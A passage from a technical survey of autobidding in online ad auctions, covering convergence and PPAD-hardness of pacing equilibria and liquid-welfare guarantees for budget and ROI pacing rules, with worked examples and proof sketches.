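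They measured *relative regret*, which is the extra utility a bidder could have had by best responding, divided by the utility of that best response. A bidder with $90 of utility that could have had $100 has a relative regret of 10%. They subtracted a penalty from the utility of any bidder that overspent. They then took the highest relative regret in each market and averaged it over the markets.

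Within ten rounds, the multipliers settled into small oscillations. By then the worst-off bidder was missing 7.5% to 12% of its possible utility. Breaking ties by choosing the lowest multiplier led to much lower revenue and welfare than choosing the highest.

The starting point for best response made a large difference. Conitzer and colleagues found equilibria directly by writing the equilibrium conditions as a *mixed-integer program* (an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers) and running a standard solver. When best response started from one of these equilibria, most markets stayed close to equilibrium, and revenue and welfare were higher than from a random start.

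A real platform, which may run tens of billions of auctions in a day, cannot simply solve for an equilibrium in this way. With ten bidders and data from 50 real combinations of country and hour, the solver finished within five minutes in 43 cases when the researchers grouped the auctions into eight items, but in only 15 cases when they used 15 items. A rough solution can still help. The researchers used the grouped version to choose starting multipliers for the gradient rule of Balseiro and Gur, then ran the rule on the full data. Regret was lower than with any uniform starting multiplier, even when they compared the worst step size for the chosen multipliers with the best step size for the uniform ones. Eight groups were enough to produce this improvement.

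### When best response does converge

Liu and Shen (2023), in *Auto-bidding with Budget and ROI Constrained Buyers*, found a condition that guarantees convergence in second-price auctions for utility maximizers with both a budget and an ROI target. The bidders draw their values independently from known distributions and all respond at once. The proof measures how strongly they react to one another. If changing the multipliers by some total amount always changes the best responses by a smaller total, by at least a fixed proportion, then each round brings the bidders closer together, and the process converges from any start. Mathematicians call such a process a *contraction*. Liu and Shen show that it is one if

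(M³ + M b ξ)(n + 1) / (12 (n − 1) bⁿ⁺² mⁿ vⁿ⁻³) < 1

Here n is the number of bidders, v is the highest possible value, and b is a lower limit on the multipliers that bidders would choose. The probability density of the values lies between m and M, and ξ limits how steeply it can change.

The condition is hard to meet. Suppose values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that m and M are both 1 and ξ is effectively 0. With two bidders, no multiplier can ever fall below about 0.71. With ten bidders, the limit is about 0.83, so budgets and ROI targets can lower bids by at most about 17%. The condition is much stricter when values are spread unevenly. If the density drops to half somewhere in that range, the factor mⁿ alone makes the left side about 1,000 times larger with ten bidders. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so best response may also converge in markets that fail it.

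When bidders have no budgets, best response can produce good outcomes even if it never converges. Dütting and Kesselheim, in *Best-Response Dynamics in Combinatorial Auctions with Item Bidding* (2017), studied bidders who bid in many second-price auctions at once and take turns updating their bids. For a broad class of valuations, they proved that welfare reaches at least a third of the optimum once every bidder has updated, and stays there, if the updates are aggressive enough but not too aggressive. Their guarantee does not cover markets like the three-bidder one, which cycles because budgets tie a bidder's bid on one item to the prices of the others.

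### Why equilibria are hard to find

Each convergence result so far relies on a favourable auction format or on restrictive assumptions. A general result for second-price auctions is unlikely because of the problem's computational complexity.

Some problems always have a solution, but it may be very hard to find. One example is finding a dead end in a huge network of one-way roads where every junction has at most one road in and one road out. A driver who starts at a junction with a road out but none in must eventually reach a dead end, but the route may pass through an astronomical number of junctions, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. *PPAD* is the class of problems that can be translated into this one. A problem is *PPAD-hard* if it is at least as hard as every problem in the class, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for them all. A method is fast in this sense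 if it runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem.

The best-known problem of this kind is finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game. Despite decades of work, no one has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it, and most researchers believe none exists.

Chen and colleagues proved that finding a pacing equilibrium in second-price auctions is PPAD-hard, as Conitzer and colleagues had suspected. The proof converts any two-player game into an auction market, so that an equilibrium of the game can be computed from an equilibrium of the market. The market has one bidder for each strategy of each player, and the bidder's multiplier represents how likely the player is to use that strategy.

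The proof relies on the second-price rule. Some items are worth far more to one bidder than to another, so the same bidder always wins them, but the loser's multiplier sets the price. The values are set so that the total a bidder pays for these items equals the cost of its strategy against the opponent's mixture of strategies. A higher-cost strategy uses up more of its bidder's budget and forces the multiplier down to a floor of one half, which represents a probability of zero. Only the lowest-cost strategies can have multipliers above the floor, so only they are played with positive probability, as a Nash equilibrium requires.

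Approximate equilibria are also hard to find. Chen and colleagues relaxed the definition of equilibrium in two ways. Bidders slightly below the highest bid may win part of an item, and each bidder only needs to spend nearly all its budget or bid nearly its full value. Finding such an outcome is still PPAD-hard when the permitted error shrinks as the number of bidders grows. The relaxed definition also covers the noisy second-price auctions of Borgs and colleagues. If those auctions converge, as Borgs and colleagues conjectured, convergence must be extremely slow in some markets unless PPAD problems are easy to solve.

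*Constant Inapproximability of Pacing Equilibria in Second-Price Auctions* (2025) later proved that the problem remains PPAD-hard even when the error is fixed, at any value below one third. Roughly, it is hard to find multipliers at which every bidder either spends two thirds of its budget or bids two thirds of its value. Yang, Kumar and Kroer (2026) report in *Impossibility of No-Regret in Multi-Agent Bidding* that the hardness now extends to any constant factor. They also credit Li and Tang with the corresponding result for value maximizers with ROI targets, for whom even an approximate autobidding equilibrium is PPAD-hard to find. Exact algorithms exist for markets with only a few bidders or items.

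### The contrast with first-price auctions

Conitzer and others showed in 2018 that first-price pacing equilibria correspond to the solutions of a *convex program*, an optimization problem in which any solution that small changes cannot improve is the best overall. Standard methods can therefore compute the equilibria in polynomial time. The equilibria are also market equilibria, the kind of outcome that the noisy first-price auctions of Borgs and colleagues approach.

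However, a first-price pacing equilibrium does not mean that every bidder is doing as well as it can. Its definition keeps the budget conditions and changes only the payment rule. Suppose only one bidder wants an item, values it at $1, and has plenty of money. In the pacing equilibrium, it bids its full value and pays $1, although a bid of 1 cent would have won. The equilibrium is easy to find in first-price auctions partly because it does not require each bidder to choose its best possible bid.

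### Consequences for learning rules

The hardness results apply to bidding programs as well as to algorithms designed to find equilibria. If a learning rule always brought second-price bidders close to equilibrium within a polynomial number of rounds, with little computation per round, then simulating all the bidders on one computer would solve a PPAD-hard problem in polynomial time. Unless a polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems, no efficient learning rule can always bring bidders close to equilibrium. This limit applies to the gradient rule of Balseiro and Gur, and also to a platform that coordinates every bidder's program.

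The argument concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out quick convergence in typical markets. Conitzer and colleagues found that the gradient rule stayed close to equilibrium in small random markets when it started at an equilibrium. Still, a platform cannot know in advance that its own market will converge quickly.

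## Half the optimum without convergence for bidders with budgets, 2022

*Budget Pacing in Repeated Auctions* (Gaitonde, Li and colleagues, 2022) bounds the liquid welfare a market produces while bidding programs are still adjusting. If all bidders have budgets and follow the small-step rule of Balseiro and Gur, the market produces on average at least half of the best possible liquid welfare, minus an error that becomes negligible in long campaigns. This holds even if the multipliers cycle or drift the whole time. The factor of 2 is the same as for equilibria in truthful auctions, but the theorem covers only budgets, not ROI targets.

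### The model

A platform runs T auctions in sequence. In each round, the bidders' values are drawn from a fixed distribution, independently of earlier rounds. Within a round, different bidders' values may be related in any way, which the convergence theorem of Balseiro and Gur does not allow.

Each bidder has a budget B, which it may never exceed, and it stops bidding when the money runs out. When a bidder has no ROI target, its contribution to liquid welfare is the smaller of B and the total value it receives.

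Unlike in the markets with ROI targets, no bidder may bid more than its value for an impression, so no bidder can buy an impression at a loss in a second-price auction. Value maximizers and utility maximizers therefore have the same best multiplier in that auction. The welfare theorem depends only on the bidding rule, so it holds for both.

### The pacing rule, round by round

The program uses the gradient rule given earlier. It bids value / (1 + μ), and after paying p it adds η × (p − ρ) to μ, which may not fall below 0. It starts at μ = 0, so its first bid is its full value. It never bids more than its remaining budget, and it keeps μ below a preset maximum. The table shows one bidder in five second-price auctions with ρ = $1 and η = 0.1.

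| Round | μ | Value | Bid | Highest rival bid | Payment | Next μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | $4.00 | $4.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | $3.00 | $2.50 | $3.00 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.1 | $3.30 | $3.00 | $1.00 | $1.00 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.1 | $2.20 | $2.00 | $2.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $3.00 | 0 | 0 |

The bidder overspends in round 1 and bids below its value for the next three rounds. In round 4 it loses an impression that it would have won by bidding its full value. In round 5 the formula gives −0.1, so μ is set to 0 and the bidder again bids its full value.

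While μ stays above zero and below its maximum, the payments over any run of rounds depend only on where μ starts and ends:

total payments = ρ × number of rounds + (final μ − initial μ) / η

Over rounds 2 and 3, for example, μ falls from 0.2 to 0.1, so the bidder must have paid $2 − $1 = $1, as it did. Each dollar paid above ρ raises μ by exactly η, and each dollar below ρ lowers it by η. The change in μ therefore determines the total paid, whatever the rival bids and the order of wins and losses.

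By the same accounting, the bidder cannot run out of money long before the end. Once μ reaches v̄/ρ − 1, where v̄ is the highest possible value, the bid cannot exceed ρ, so no payment can raise μ further. The bidder's spending is therefore never more than about (v̄/ρ − 1)/η dollars ahead of schedule. If v̄ is $4, ρ is $1 and η is 0.001, that is $3,000 out of a budget of $1 million for a million rounds.

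### Core auctions

The theorem covers every *core auction*. In such an auction, no bidder pays more than its bid for what it receives, and no group of bidders could do better by leaving the auction and making its own deal with the seller. For any group S, the following must hold:

payments by bidders outside S + value of S's items at S's bids ≥ value of the best allocation to S at S's bids

Suppose two bidders bid $5 and $3 for one impression. In a second-price auction, the winner pays $3, and the loser cannot profitably offer the platform more. If the winner paid only $2, the loser could offer $2.50, and both the loser and the platform would gain. So for a single impression, the condition means that the highest bidder wins and pays between the second-highest bid and its own. First-price and second-price auctions both meet the condition.

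Gaitonde and colleagues prove that the generalized second-price auction qualifies too. Suppose two slots get 100 and 50 clicks, and three bidders bid $3, $2 and $1 a click. The top bidder pays $200 for the first slot, and the middle bidder gets 50 clicks worth $100 at its bid. Together, the platform and the two lower bidders therefore get $300 in value. Without the top bidder, they would get only $200 + $50 = $250.

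A core auction always chooses the allocation with the highest total value at the submitted bids. This excludes auctions with reserve prices that can leave an impression unsold, as well as the boosts and lotteries described earlier, which sometimes give the impression to a lower bidder. Some of those designs have better equilibrium bounds than 2, but this theorem does not apply to them.

### The welfare theorem

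If all n bidders follow the rule in a core auction, then

expected liquid welfare ≥ ½ × best possible expected liquid welfare − error

where the error is at most a constant times n × v̄ × √(T × log(v̄nT)), with money in units that make v̄ at least 1. The best possible welfare is what a planner could achieve who knew every value in advance, including those of future rounds. The theorem holds for any step sizes, and each bidder may use a different one.

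The best possible welfare grows in proportion to T, while the error grows only slightly faster than √T. Working through the proof gives a constant of about one half in the error term. With ten bidders, values of at most $1, and a best possible welfare averaging 50 cents a round, the error after 1,000 rounds is larger than half the optimum, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The guarantee rises to about 16% of the optimum after 10,000 rounds, 46% after a million and 49.5% after 100 million. Large advertisers take part in enough auctions for the guarantee to be close to one half, but small campaigns may not.

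The factor of one half cannot be improved for this rule in second-price auctions. Suppose that in every round bidder 1 values the impression at $100 and has a budget of $1 per round, while bidder 2 values it at $1 and has plenty of money. Both start by bidding their full value. Bidder 1 wins every round and pays $1, exactly its per-round budget, while bidder 2 pays nothing, so each bidder's μ stays at 0. Liquid welfare is only $1 per round, because bidder 1's contribution is capped at its budget. A planner would give bidder 1 one round in a hundred, enough to reach the cap, and give bidder 2 the rest, for a total of $1.99 per round.

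### The proof

The proof compares the market with the planner's allocation, bidder by bidder. The planner never needs to give a bidder more than ρ of value per round on average, because value beyond the budget does not count.

Some bidders receive at least their budget B in value over the campaign. Each contributes B to liquid welfare, the most that bidder could contribute under the planner's allocation.

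Every other bidder receives less than B in value and never pays more than an impression is worth, so it never runs out of money. Its rounds are either *shaded rounds*, in which μ is above zero, or *full-value rounds*, in which μ is zero and it bids its full value.

**Shaded rounds.** Gaitonde and colleagues define an *epoch* as a full-value round and any shaded rounds that directly follow it. In the table, rounds 1 to 4 form one epoch and round 5 forms another. When an epoch's last shaded round begins, μ is still above zero, so the bidder must have paid more than ρ per round on average in the epoch's earlier rounds. In rounds 1 to 3, it paid $4, which is more than 3 × $1. An epoch has as many rounds before its last one as it has shaded rounds, so its payments total at least ρ for every shaded round.

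The value of the impressions is at least what the bidder paid for them. The bidder also keeps its surplus from the full-value round, meaning the value it won minus its payment. Over an epoch, therefore,

value received ≥ ρ × number of shaded rounds + surplus in the full-value round

In the table, the right side for rounds 1 to 4 is $3 + $1 = $4, and the bidder received $7.30.

When a bidder bids its full value and loses, the winner of any core auction must pay at least that value. In round 5, the bidder bid $2 and lost to a bid of $3, so the winner must pay at least $2, which is the most the planner could have gained by giving the bidder the impression. With several slots, the core condition implies that the total surplus of the bidders who bid full value in a round, plus everyone's payments, is at least the value the planner would give those bidders.

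**Adding up.** Each shaded round has brought the bidder at least ρ on average, which matches the planner's average. In each full-value round, surplus and payments together match what the planner gives. Summing over all bidders and rounds gives

liquid welfare + total payments ≥ best possible liquid welfare − error

As before, total payments are at most liquid welfare, so twice the liquid welfare is at least the optimum minus the error. In the example with bidders worth $100 and $1, liquid welfare and payments are each $1 per round, and their sum of $2 is just above the planner's $1.99.

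### Why the proof needs no equilibrium

The equilibrium proofs also use payments to bound the lost value, but they assume each bidder has already found its best multiplier. This proof relies on the update rule instead. If a bidder spends too little, its μ falls by η × ρ after every round without a payment until it bids its full value, so it cannot keep bidding low while a rival takes impressions cheaply. The proof does not depend on whether a different multiplier would have served the bidder better.

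The proof allows bidders to depart from the bidding formula. While μ is above zero, a bidder may bid any amount up to its value, as long as it updates μ by the rule and bids its full value when μ is zero. For example, if it bid nothing while μ was above zero, μ would soon return to zero.

The theorem therefore covers markets in which the rule does not converge. One is the earlier market with items A and B, where small steps lead away from equilibrium, provided that the platform picks one of the two items at random in each round. The theorem also holds when finding an equilibrium is PPAD-hard, because the bidders do not have to find one. But the argument depends on how this particular rule works, since the paper gives an example in which bidders have no regret and liquid welfare is still very low.

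### Why the path cannot pick out unusual rounds

The sum above has a gap because the planner gives a bidder at most ρ per round on average but may give much more in some rounds than in others. For example, if ρ is $1, the planner might give the bidder $2 or nothing with equal chance. If the shaded rounds tended to be the $2 rounds, counting them at $1 each would understate the optimum. If the full-value rounds tended to be the $2 rounds, the total would exceed the budget, and a bidder who had contributed its whole budget would no longer match that total.

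Neither can happen, because the program sets μ from past results before the platform draws the new values. Past results don't affect that draw, so the planner's average is the same in shaded and full-value rounds.

Luck can still make the totals differ in a particular campaign. Gaitonde and colleagues bound this difference with a version of the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality, which limits how far a sum of bounded random amounts can drift from its expected value when each new amount is unpredictable from the past. In the $2 example with a million rounds and ten bidders, the probability that a bidder's total exceeds $1 million by more than about $8,200 is less than one in 100 trillion. The error term in the theorem comes from this step.

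The argument requires every round's values to come from the same distribution. Real traffic varies by hour and season, and the guarantee can fail when values change over time. Suppose a campaign lasts a million rounds, but impressions are worth nothing to anyone until the last 10,000. In those rounds, bidder 1 values each impression at $100 and has a budget of $1 million, while a rival with a very large budget values each at $10. The best outcome is for bidder 1 to win all 10,000, which would be worth $1 million and which it could easily afford.

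The rule instead holds bidder 1 to about $1 per round, as if it had been spending all along. With η = 0.001, bidder 1 wins the first 1,000 or so of these rounds at $10 each while μ climbs to 9. It then bids $10 and wins about one round in ten. Total liquid welfare is about $271,000, or 27% of the optimum. The rule fails because μ cannot fall below zero during the early rounds, so μ does not reflect the money bidder 1 has saved.

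### Other update rules

The first version of the paper left open whether other learning rules have the same guarantee. In December 2025, Gaitonde and colleagues extended the theorem to three "optimistic" variants of the basic rule, which adjust μ partly based on a guess about the next round. In each round, the *gap* is the payment minus ρ.

- *Optimistic gradient descent* adds η times the latest gap to μ and subtracts up to half of η times the gap before it. In round 2 of the table, the latest gap is −$1 and the previous one is $2. At the full correction, μ falls from 0.2 to 0 instead of 0.1.
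- *Optimistic mirror descent* keeps a background value that follows the basic rule, and bids with a μ that is one step further on, using a prediction of the next gap. If the prediction is simply the latest gap, the background value after round 1 is 0.2, and the program bids with μ = 0.4.
- *Optimistic follow-the-regularized-leader* recomputes μ in each round as η times the sum of all past gaps and the predicted next one, or 0 if that is negative. Unlike the basic rule, it carries early underspending forward.

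Bidders may use different methods in the same market, and the predictions may be arbitrarily bad as long as they are no larger than v̄. The guarantee is slightly weaker. The factor of one half becomes (1 − c)/2, where

c = 4 × v̄ × √(η/ρ)

for the bidder with the largest η/ρ. The error term is unchanged. The bound therefore approaches one half only if step sizes become small relative to per-round budgets, a condition that the basic rule does not need. If v̄ is $1, ρ is 10 cents and η is 1/√T, then c is 0.4 after a million rounds, and the guaranteed share is 30% before the error. After 100 million rounds, it is about 44%.

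The factor is weaker because these rules do not tie payments to μ exactly. Over an epoch, payments can fall short of ρ per shaded round by up to v̄ in total. In a long epoch, this shortfall is small compared with total payments. In a short epoch, μ does not have time to rise far above zero, so the bidder bids close to its full value throughout, and the winner's payment still covers nearly all of any loss.

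## Half the optimum with budgets and return targets together, 2023 to 2024

Many autobidding services let advertisers set a target return, which the 2022 theorem does not cover. In a paper first released in January 2023, Lucier and colleagues designed a bidding program that handles a budget and an ROI target together. They proved that when every bidder uses it, the market again achieves on average at least half of the best possible liquid welfare, minus an error that becomes negligible in long campaigns. As before, the guarantee holds even if the multipliers never converge.

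The program also takes a maximum bid, as in the earlier instruction to pay at most $2 per click on average and never more than $10 for one click. An impression's value is the most the program may bid for it, so at $10 a click, an impression with a 10% chance of a click has a value of $1. The ROI target is r = 10/2 = 5, and dividing the value by r gives 20 cents, the impression's worth at $2 a click. No bid may exceed the value, and r is at least 1. If r is 1, the maximum bid already guarantees the target, and only the budget matters.

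### Why a return target is harder to keep than a budget

A program can always keep to a budget by stopping when the money runs out, but it can miss an ROI target in the first round and never get a chance to recover. In the paper's example, a bidder with a target of r = 2 bids in second-price auctions for impressions worth $1 each to it. The highest rival bid is 25 or 75 cents, with equal chance. If the bidder always bids $1, it wins every round and pays 50 cents on average, which just meets the target. But if it wins the first round at 75 cents and the rivals then bid 75 cents for the rest of the campaign, no later win can make up the shortfall.

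Bidding value / r, which is 50 cents here, is always safe because no win can cost more than the target allows. But it wins only the 25-cent rounds, so the program starts with this bid and raises it as it builds up *slack*, the total value won minus r times the total payments.

### The rule for the return target

With only an ROI target, the program starts at μ = r − 1, bids value / (1 + μ), and updates

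new μ = μ − η × (value won − r × payment)

If μ falls below zero, the program keeps the negative number but bids its full value. In the example, η is 0.2, so μ starts at 1. A win at 25 cents adds 50 cents of slack and lowers μ by 0.1. A win at 75 cents uses up 50 cents of slack and raises μ by 0.1. A loss changes neither.

| Round | μ | Bid | Highest rival bid | Result | Total slack | Next μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
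| 1 | 1.0 | $0.50 | $0.25 | wins | $0.50 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.9 | $0.53 | $0.75 | loses | $0.50 | 0.9 |
| 3 to 8 | 0.9 down to 0.4 | $0.53 up to $0.71 | $0.25 | wins all six | $3.50 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 0.3 | $0.77 | $0.75 | wins | $3.00 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.4 | $0.71 | $0.75 | loses | $3.00 | 0.4 |
| 11 | 0.4 | $0.71 | $0.25 | wins | $3.50 | 0.3 |

The bid passes 75 cents in round 9, once μ is below one third. After that, μ never rises above 0.4, because at 0.4 the program loses the 75-cent rounds. When μ is 0.3 or below, the program wins every round, and μ is equally likely to rise or fall. Over a long campaign, μ drifts downwards and spends a shrinking share of its time at 0.4, so the program eventually wins nearly every round.

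### Why the target holds with certainty

Because every update is η times the change in slack, μ is a running record of the total:

μ = (r − 1) − η × slack

The program therefore bids high only when it has a lot of slack to lose. Suppose the slack is S when a round begins and μ is above zero. The bid is then value / (r − η × S). If the program wins, it pays a price p that is at most its bid, and rearranging gives

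r × p − value ≤ η × p × S

The left side is the slack that the round uses. If η is at most 1/v̄, where v̄ is the highest possible value, then η × p is at most 1, and the round uses no more than S. Slack starts at zero, so it can never become negative. In round 9, for example, the limit was 0.2 × 0.75 × $3.50, or about 53 cents, and the round used 50 cents.

If μ is below zero, the slack is more than (r − 1) × v̄, the most that a single full-value bid can use up.

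The argument relies only on the program's own bids and the rule that no winner pays more than its bid, so the guarantee holds in both first-price and second-price auctions, even if an adversary chooses the rival bids. It also holds after every round, so the advertiser never falls below its target partway through the campaign.

### Two variables, one bid

The full program keeps one pacing variable for each limit, μᴿ for the ROI target and μᴮ for the budget.

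1. It starts with μᴿ = r − 1 and μᴮ = v̄/ρ − 1.
2. In each round, it sets μ to the largest of μᴿ, μᴮ and 0, and bids value / (1 + μ).
3. It observes whether it won and the price p it paid (zero if it lost).
4. It adds η × (r × p − value won) to μᴿ.
5. It adds η × (p − ρ) to μᴮ.

A larger μ means a lower bid, so the program always follows the more cautious variable. Each variable may have its own step size.

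The budget variable records the money saved so far, which is ρ times the number of past rounds, minus total payments. It starts at the level where no bid can exceed ρ. By the same reasoning as for the target, the payment in a round can exceed ρ by at most the money saved, provided that η is at most 1/v̄ and 1/ρ. The bid is never higher than either variable alone would give, so both guarantees hold.

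Suppose the bidder in the example also has a per-round budget of 20 cents. With v̄ = $1, μᴮ starts at 4, and the first bid is 20 cents. The program loses for about 25 rounds while μᴮ falls, then starts winning the 25-cent rounds. Eventually its bid hovers around 75 cents, where it wins all the 25-cent rounds and about a fifth of the 75-cent rounds, for an average payment of 20 cents. It gets about $3 of value per dollar, well above the target of $2, so μᴿ falls far below zero and does not affect the bid.

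Step 4 updates μᴿ even in rounds where μᴮ set the bid, and step 5 does the reverse. The usual guarantees for gradient steps therefore don't apply, because they assume that each update uses the results of that variable's own bid. Earlier programs that handled both limits blended the two variables, giving more weight to whichever limit was tighter. Lucier and colleagues update both variables in full because their welfare proof depends on the records of slack.

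Letting μᴮ go negative also helps when the valuable impressions come late. In the earlier example, where impressions are worthless until the last 10,000 of a million rounds, the 2022 rule produced 27% of the optimum because resetting μ to zero erased the record of the money saved. The new program's μᴮ would be about −891 by the time those rounds begin, so Bidder 1 would bid its full value and win all 10,000 impressions, which is the best outcome. The welfare theorem doesn't guarantee this in general, because it still assumes that every round's values come from the same distribution.

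### The welfare theorem

If all n bidders use the program in a core auction, with suitable step sizes, then

expected liquid welfare ≥ ½ × optimal ex-ante liquid welfare − error

where the error is at most a constant times n × v̄ × √(T × log(v̄nT)), as in the budget-only theorem.

*Ex-ante liquid welfare* applies each bidder's budget cap to its expected value, not to the value it actually receives. Suppose a bidder with a $1 budget and r = 1 receives either $2 of value or nothing, with equal chance. Its ordinary liquid welfare is $1 or nothing, which averages 50 cents. Its ex-ante liquid welfare is $1, because its expected value is $1, which is within the budget. The ex-ante optimum is never lower than the expected ordinary optimum, so a guarantee of half the ex-ante optimum is slightly stronger than a guarantee of half the ordinary one.

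The factor of one half cannot be improved for this program either. In the earlier example with bidders worth $100 and $1, bidder 1 starts by bidding $1, which ties with bidder 2. If bidder 1 wins ties, it pays exactly its per-round budget in every round, and its bid never changes. Liquid welfare is then $1 a round, when $1.99 is possible.

In first-price auctions, the theorem gives a better guarantee than the equilibrium results do. The price of anarchy in these auctions is unbounded when value maximizers with budgets must each use one fixed multiplier, because an advertiser may have to choose between winning more than it can afford and winning nothing. A program that keeps adjusting its bid can spend its budget by winning some impressions and losing others.

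### What the second limit adds to the proof

The proof again compares each bidder with a planner's allocation. Bidders whose contribution has reached their budget already match the planner, so the proof focuses on the others. The budget-only proof separated rounds with full-value bids from rounds with lower bids, while this one separates them at a bid of value / r, where μ = r − 1.

Slack is never negative, so μᴿ never exceeds r − 1. So whenever a bidder bids less than value / r, the budget variable must be the cause. The proof can therefore handle the two limits separately, even though the program may switch between them at any time.

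A bidder that bids at least value / r and wins adds value / r to liquid welfare until it reaches its budget. If it loses, the winner pays at least value / r, which covers the loss.

**Low bids.** A bid below value / r belongs to a stretch of rounds governed by the budget. As in the 2022 proof, the bidder's payments average at least ρ per round over such a stretch, counting the last high-bid round before it. Each payment in the stretch is less than value / r, so the bidder contributes at least as much as it would under the planner's allocation, which gives it at most ρ per round on average.

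**Rounds near the threshold.** The payment in that last high-bid round counts towards the stretch that follows, so the proof must subtract it from the round itself, which can leave too little to cover what the planner would have obtained. Suppose the bidder's value / r is 50 cents, and it bids 75 cents to beat a rival whose bid and value / r are both 70 cents. The planner would have given the impression to the rival, for 70 cents. The bidder's 50 cents plus the 70-cent payment would cover that, but subtracting the payment leaves only 50 cents, which is 20 cents short. If bidders crossed the threshold often, such shortfalls could add up to as much as the welfare.

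They do not, because μ moves in small steps. A stretch can begin only after a round in which μ was within η × (v̄ + ρ) of the threshold. If η is 0.01, v̄ is $1, ρ is 20 cents and r is 2, the bid for a $1 impression in such a round is at most 50.3 cents. The winner's value / r is then almost as high as its bid, and so at most a fraction of a cent below the value / r of any high bidder it beat. The proof subtracts payments only in these near-threshold rounds.

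| Bid | What the proof counts for the bidder |
|---|---|
| Well above value / r | value / r if it wins; otherwise the winner's payment covers the loss |
| At or just above value / r | the same, minus the bidder's own payment |
| Below value / r | ρ |

Summing over bidders and rounds shows that liquid welfare plus total payments is at least the optimum minus the error. Total payments are at most liquid welfare, which gives the factor of one half. This bound on payments requires that the program never miss its ROI target, because a bidder that missed its target could pay more than it adds to liquid welfare.

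### How large the steps must be

Near-threshold rounds add an error of at most η × (v̄ + ρ)² per bidder per round, on top of the error from luck in the budget-only proof. To keep it small, the theorem requires steps no larger than

v̄/(v̄ + ρ) × √(log(v̄nT)/T)

The theorem also needs a lower limit on the steps, which the paper omits. The proof starts counting at a round when μ is at or below r − 1, but a bidder with a tight budget starts above that level and may stay there a long time if its steps are tiny. Suppose bidder 1 has a per-round budget of 10 cents and values 1% of impressions at $1 and the rest at 10 cents. It starts by bidding a tenth of its value, which is 1 cent for most impressions. A rival with plenty of money values each impression at 1.1 cents and wins 99% of them. If bidder 1's steps are small enough, this lasts the whole campaign, and liquid welfare is about 2 cents a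 round instead of about 10.

Over a million rounds with steps at the upper limit, the slow start leaves at most about $2,600 of bidder 1's $100,000 budget unspent before its bid reaches value / r. The theorem therefore holds for steps near the limit, with an extra error that grows roughly like √T and is larger for bidders whose per-round budget is small compared with v̄. A program can shorten the slow start by starting μᴮ lower, but it may then overspend its budget by an amount of order √T.

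### When some bidders use a different program

Lucier and colleagues assume that every advertiser uses their bidding program. They reason that the platform usually supplies the program, and that an advertiser would need a substantial advantage to justify building its own. The assumption is less likely to hold where outside firms sell bidding programs.

However, the proof works under weaker assumptions than the theorem states. For each bidder, it uses only that bidder's own updates and the prices that others pay. It also holds for any feasible planner's allocation, including one that gives nothing to bidders who use other programs. As long as those bidders respect their own limits, the market still produces at least half of what the remaining bidders could produce by themselves, minus the error. If the bidders who use other programs account for 10% of the optimum, the guarantee falls from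 50% of the optimum to 45%.

### Whether advertisers report their limits truthfully

The theorem measures liquid welfare using the limits advertisers enter. An advertiser who would spend $1,000 but enters $500 counts as having a $500 budget, so the guarantee means less if advertisers gain by misreporting.

Alimohammadi and others proposed a strict test of truthful reporting in 2023. An auction passes if the worst equilibrium after a truthful report is at least as good for the advertiser as the best equilibrium after any other report. Second-price auctions fail, and first-price auctions pass only if each program uses a single multiplier.

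The test is very demanding when a market has several equilibria. In the symmetric market described earlier, bidder 2 wins its $2 favourite in one equilibrium and nothing in another. It can still win its favourite in an equilibrium if it declares a slightly stricter return target, so its best outcome after misreporting is better than its worst truthful outcome, even though the false report gained it nothing.

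*Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (Liaw and Zhu, 2025) uses two tests. The first compares the worst equilibrium after a truthful report with the worst after a stricter one, and the second compares the best equilibria in the same way. Second-price auctions pass both tests for advertisers with return targets and no budgets, but when each program must use a single multiplier, Liaw and Zhu prove this only for two advertisers. Their proof for the general case also relies on equilibria in which some bids are unlimited, which the maximum bids of Lucier and colleagues rule out.

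### Advertisers who choose their budgets strategically

Feng, Lucier and Slivkins (2023), in *Strategic Budget Selection in a Competitive Autobidding World*, ask how much welfare the market loses when advertisers do misreport. Each advertiser gives its program a budget and a maximum bid, and the programs then compete in first-price auctions. The advertisers' real preferences can be more complicated. For example, each extra click may be worth less to them than the last, and each extra dollar spent may hurt more. Liquid welfare depends on these real preferences, not on what the advertisers declare.

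Feng and colleagues assume that the programs settle at the first-price pacing equilibrium, where prices are unique. In that equilibrium, a maximum bid is equivalent to an ROI target, because a bidder gets the same return on everything it wins.

Suppose a batch of identical impressions is worth $1,000 to advertiser 1 and $800 to advertiser 2, and both maximize profit. If they declare their true values and no budgets, advertiser 1 wins the batch for $1,000 and makes no profit. Both can do better by declaring small budgets, because they then split the batch in proportion to their spending. In one equilibrium they declare about $247 and $198. Advertiser 1 gets 56% of the batch and a profit of about $309, and liquid welfare is about $911 instead of $1,000. In another equilibrium, advertiser 1 declares a budget of $800 and wins the whole batch, which is efficient.

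Feng and colleagues prove that at any *pure* equilibrium, where no advertiser randomizes its reports, liquid welfare is at least half of the optimum. The bound is tight. Some markets have no pure equilibrium, but all have a *mixed* one, where advertisers may randomize. At any mixed equilibrium, liquid welfare is at least a quarter of the optimum, even when advertisers don't know one another's preferences. The exact price of anarchy in these cases is between 2 and 4.

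The proof for pure equilibria depends on how much an advertiser's own spending raises prices. If a rival spends $1 on a batch, an advertiser needs to spend $9 to win 90% of it but $99 to win 99%. Prices rise this steeply only for an advertiser that already wins nearly the whole batch. An advertiser that gets much less than it would in the best allocation could therefore buy more at close to current prices. If those prices were low, it would raise its budget. Prices must therefore be high at equilibrium, and the other advertisers' payments cover the lost value.

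At a mixed equilibrium, prices are random, so the effect of a small budget change is harder to calculate. The proof instead uses one alternative for each advertiser, which is to declare a budget equal to the expected cost of its share of the best allocation at the prices that would hold without that advertiser. Spending this budget pushes prices up, so the advertiser is guaranteed only half the value of that share on average, which accounts for the extra factor of 2.

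The guarantees still hold if advertisers can declare only budgets, but not if they can declare only maximum bids or ROI targets. Suppose each of 100 small advertisers values a batch of impressions at $10,000 but has only 50 cents to spend. Two larger advertisers have $1 each and value the batch at $2, except on rare days when they do not want it. The best outcome splits the batch among the small advertisers, for a liquid welfare of $50.

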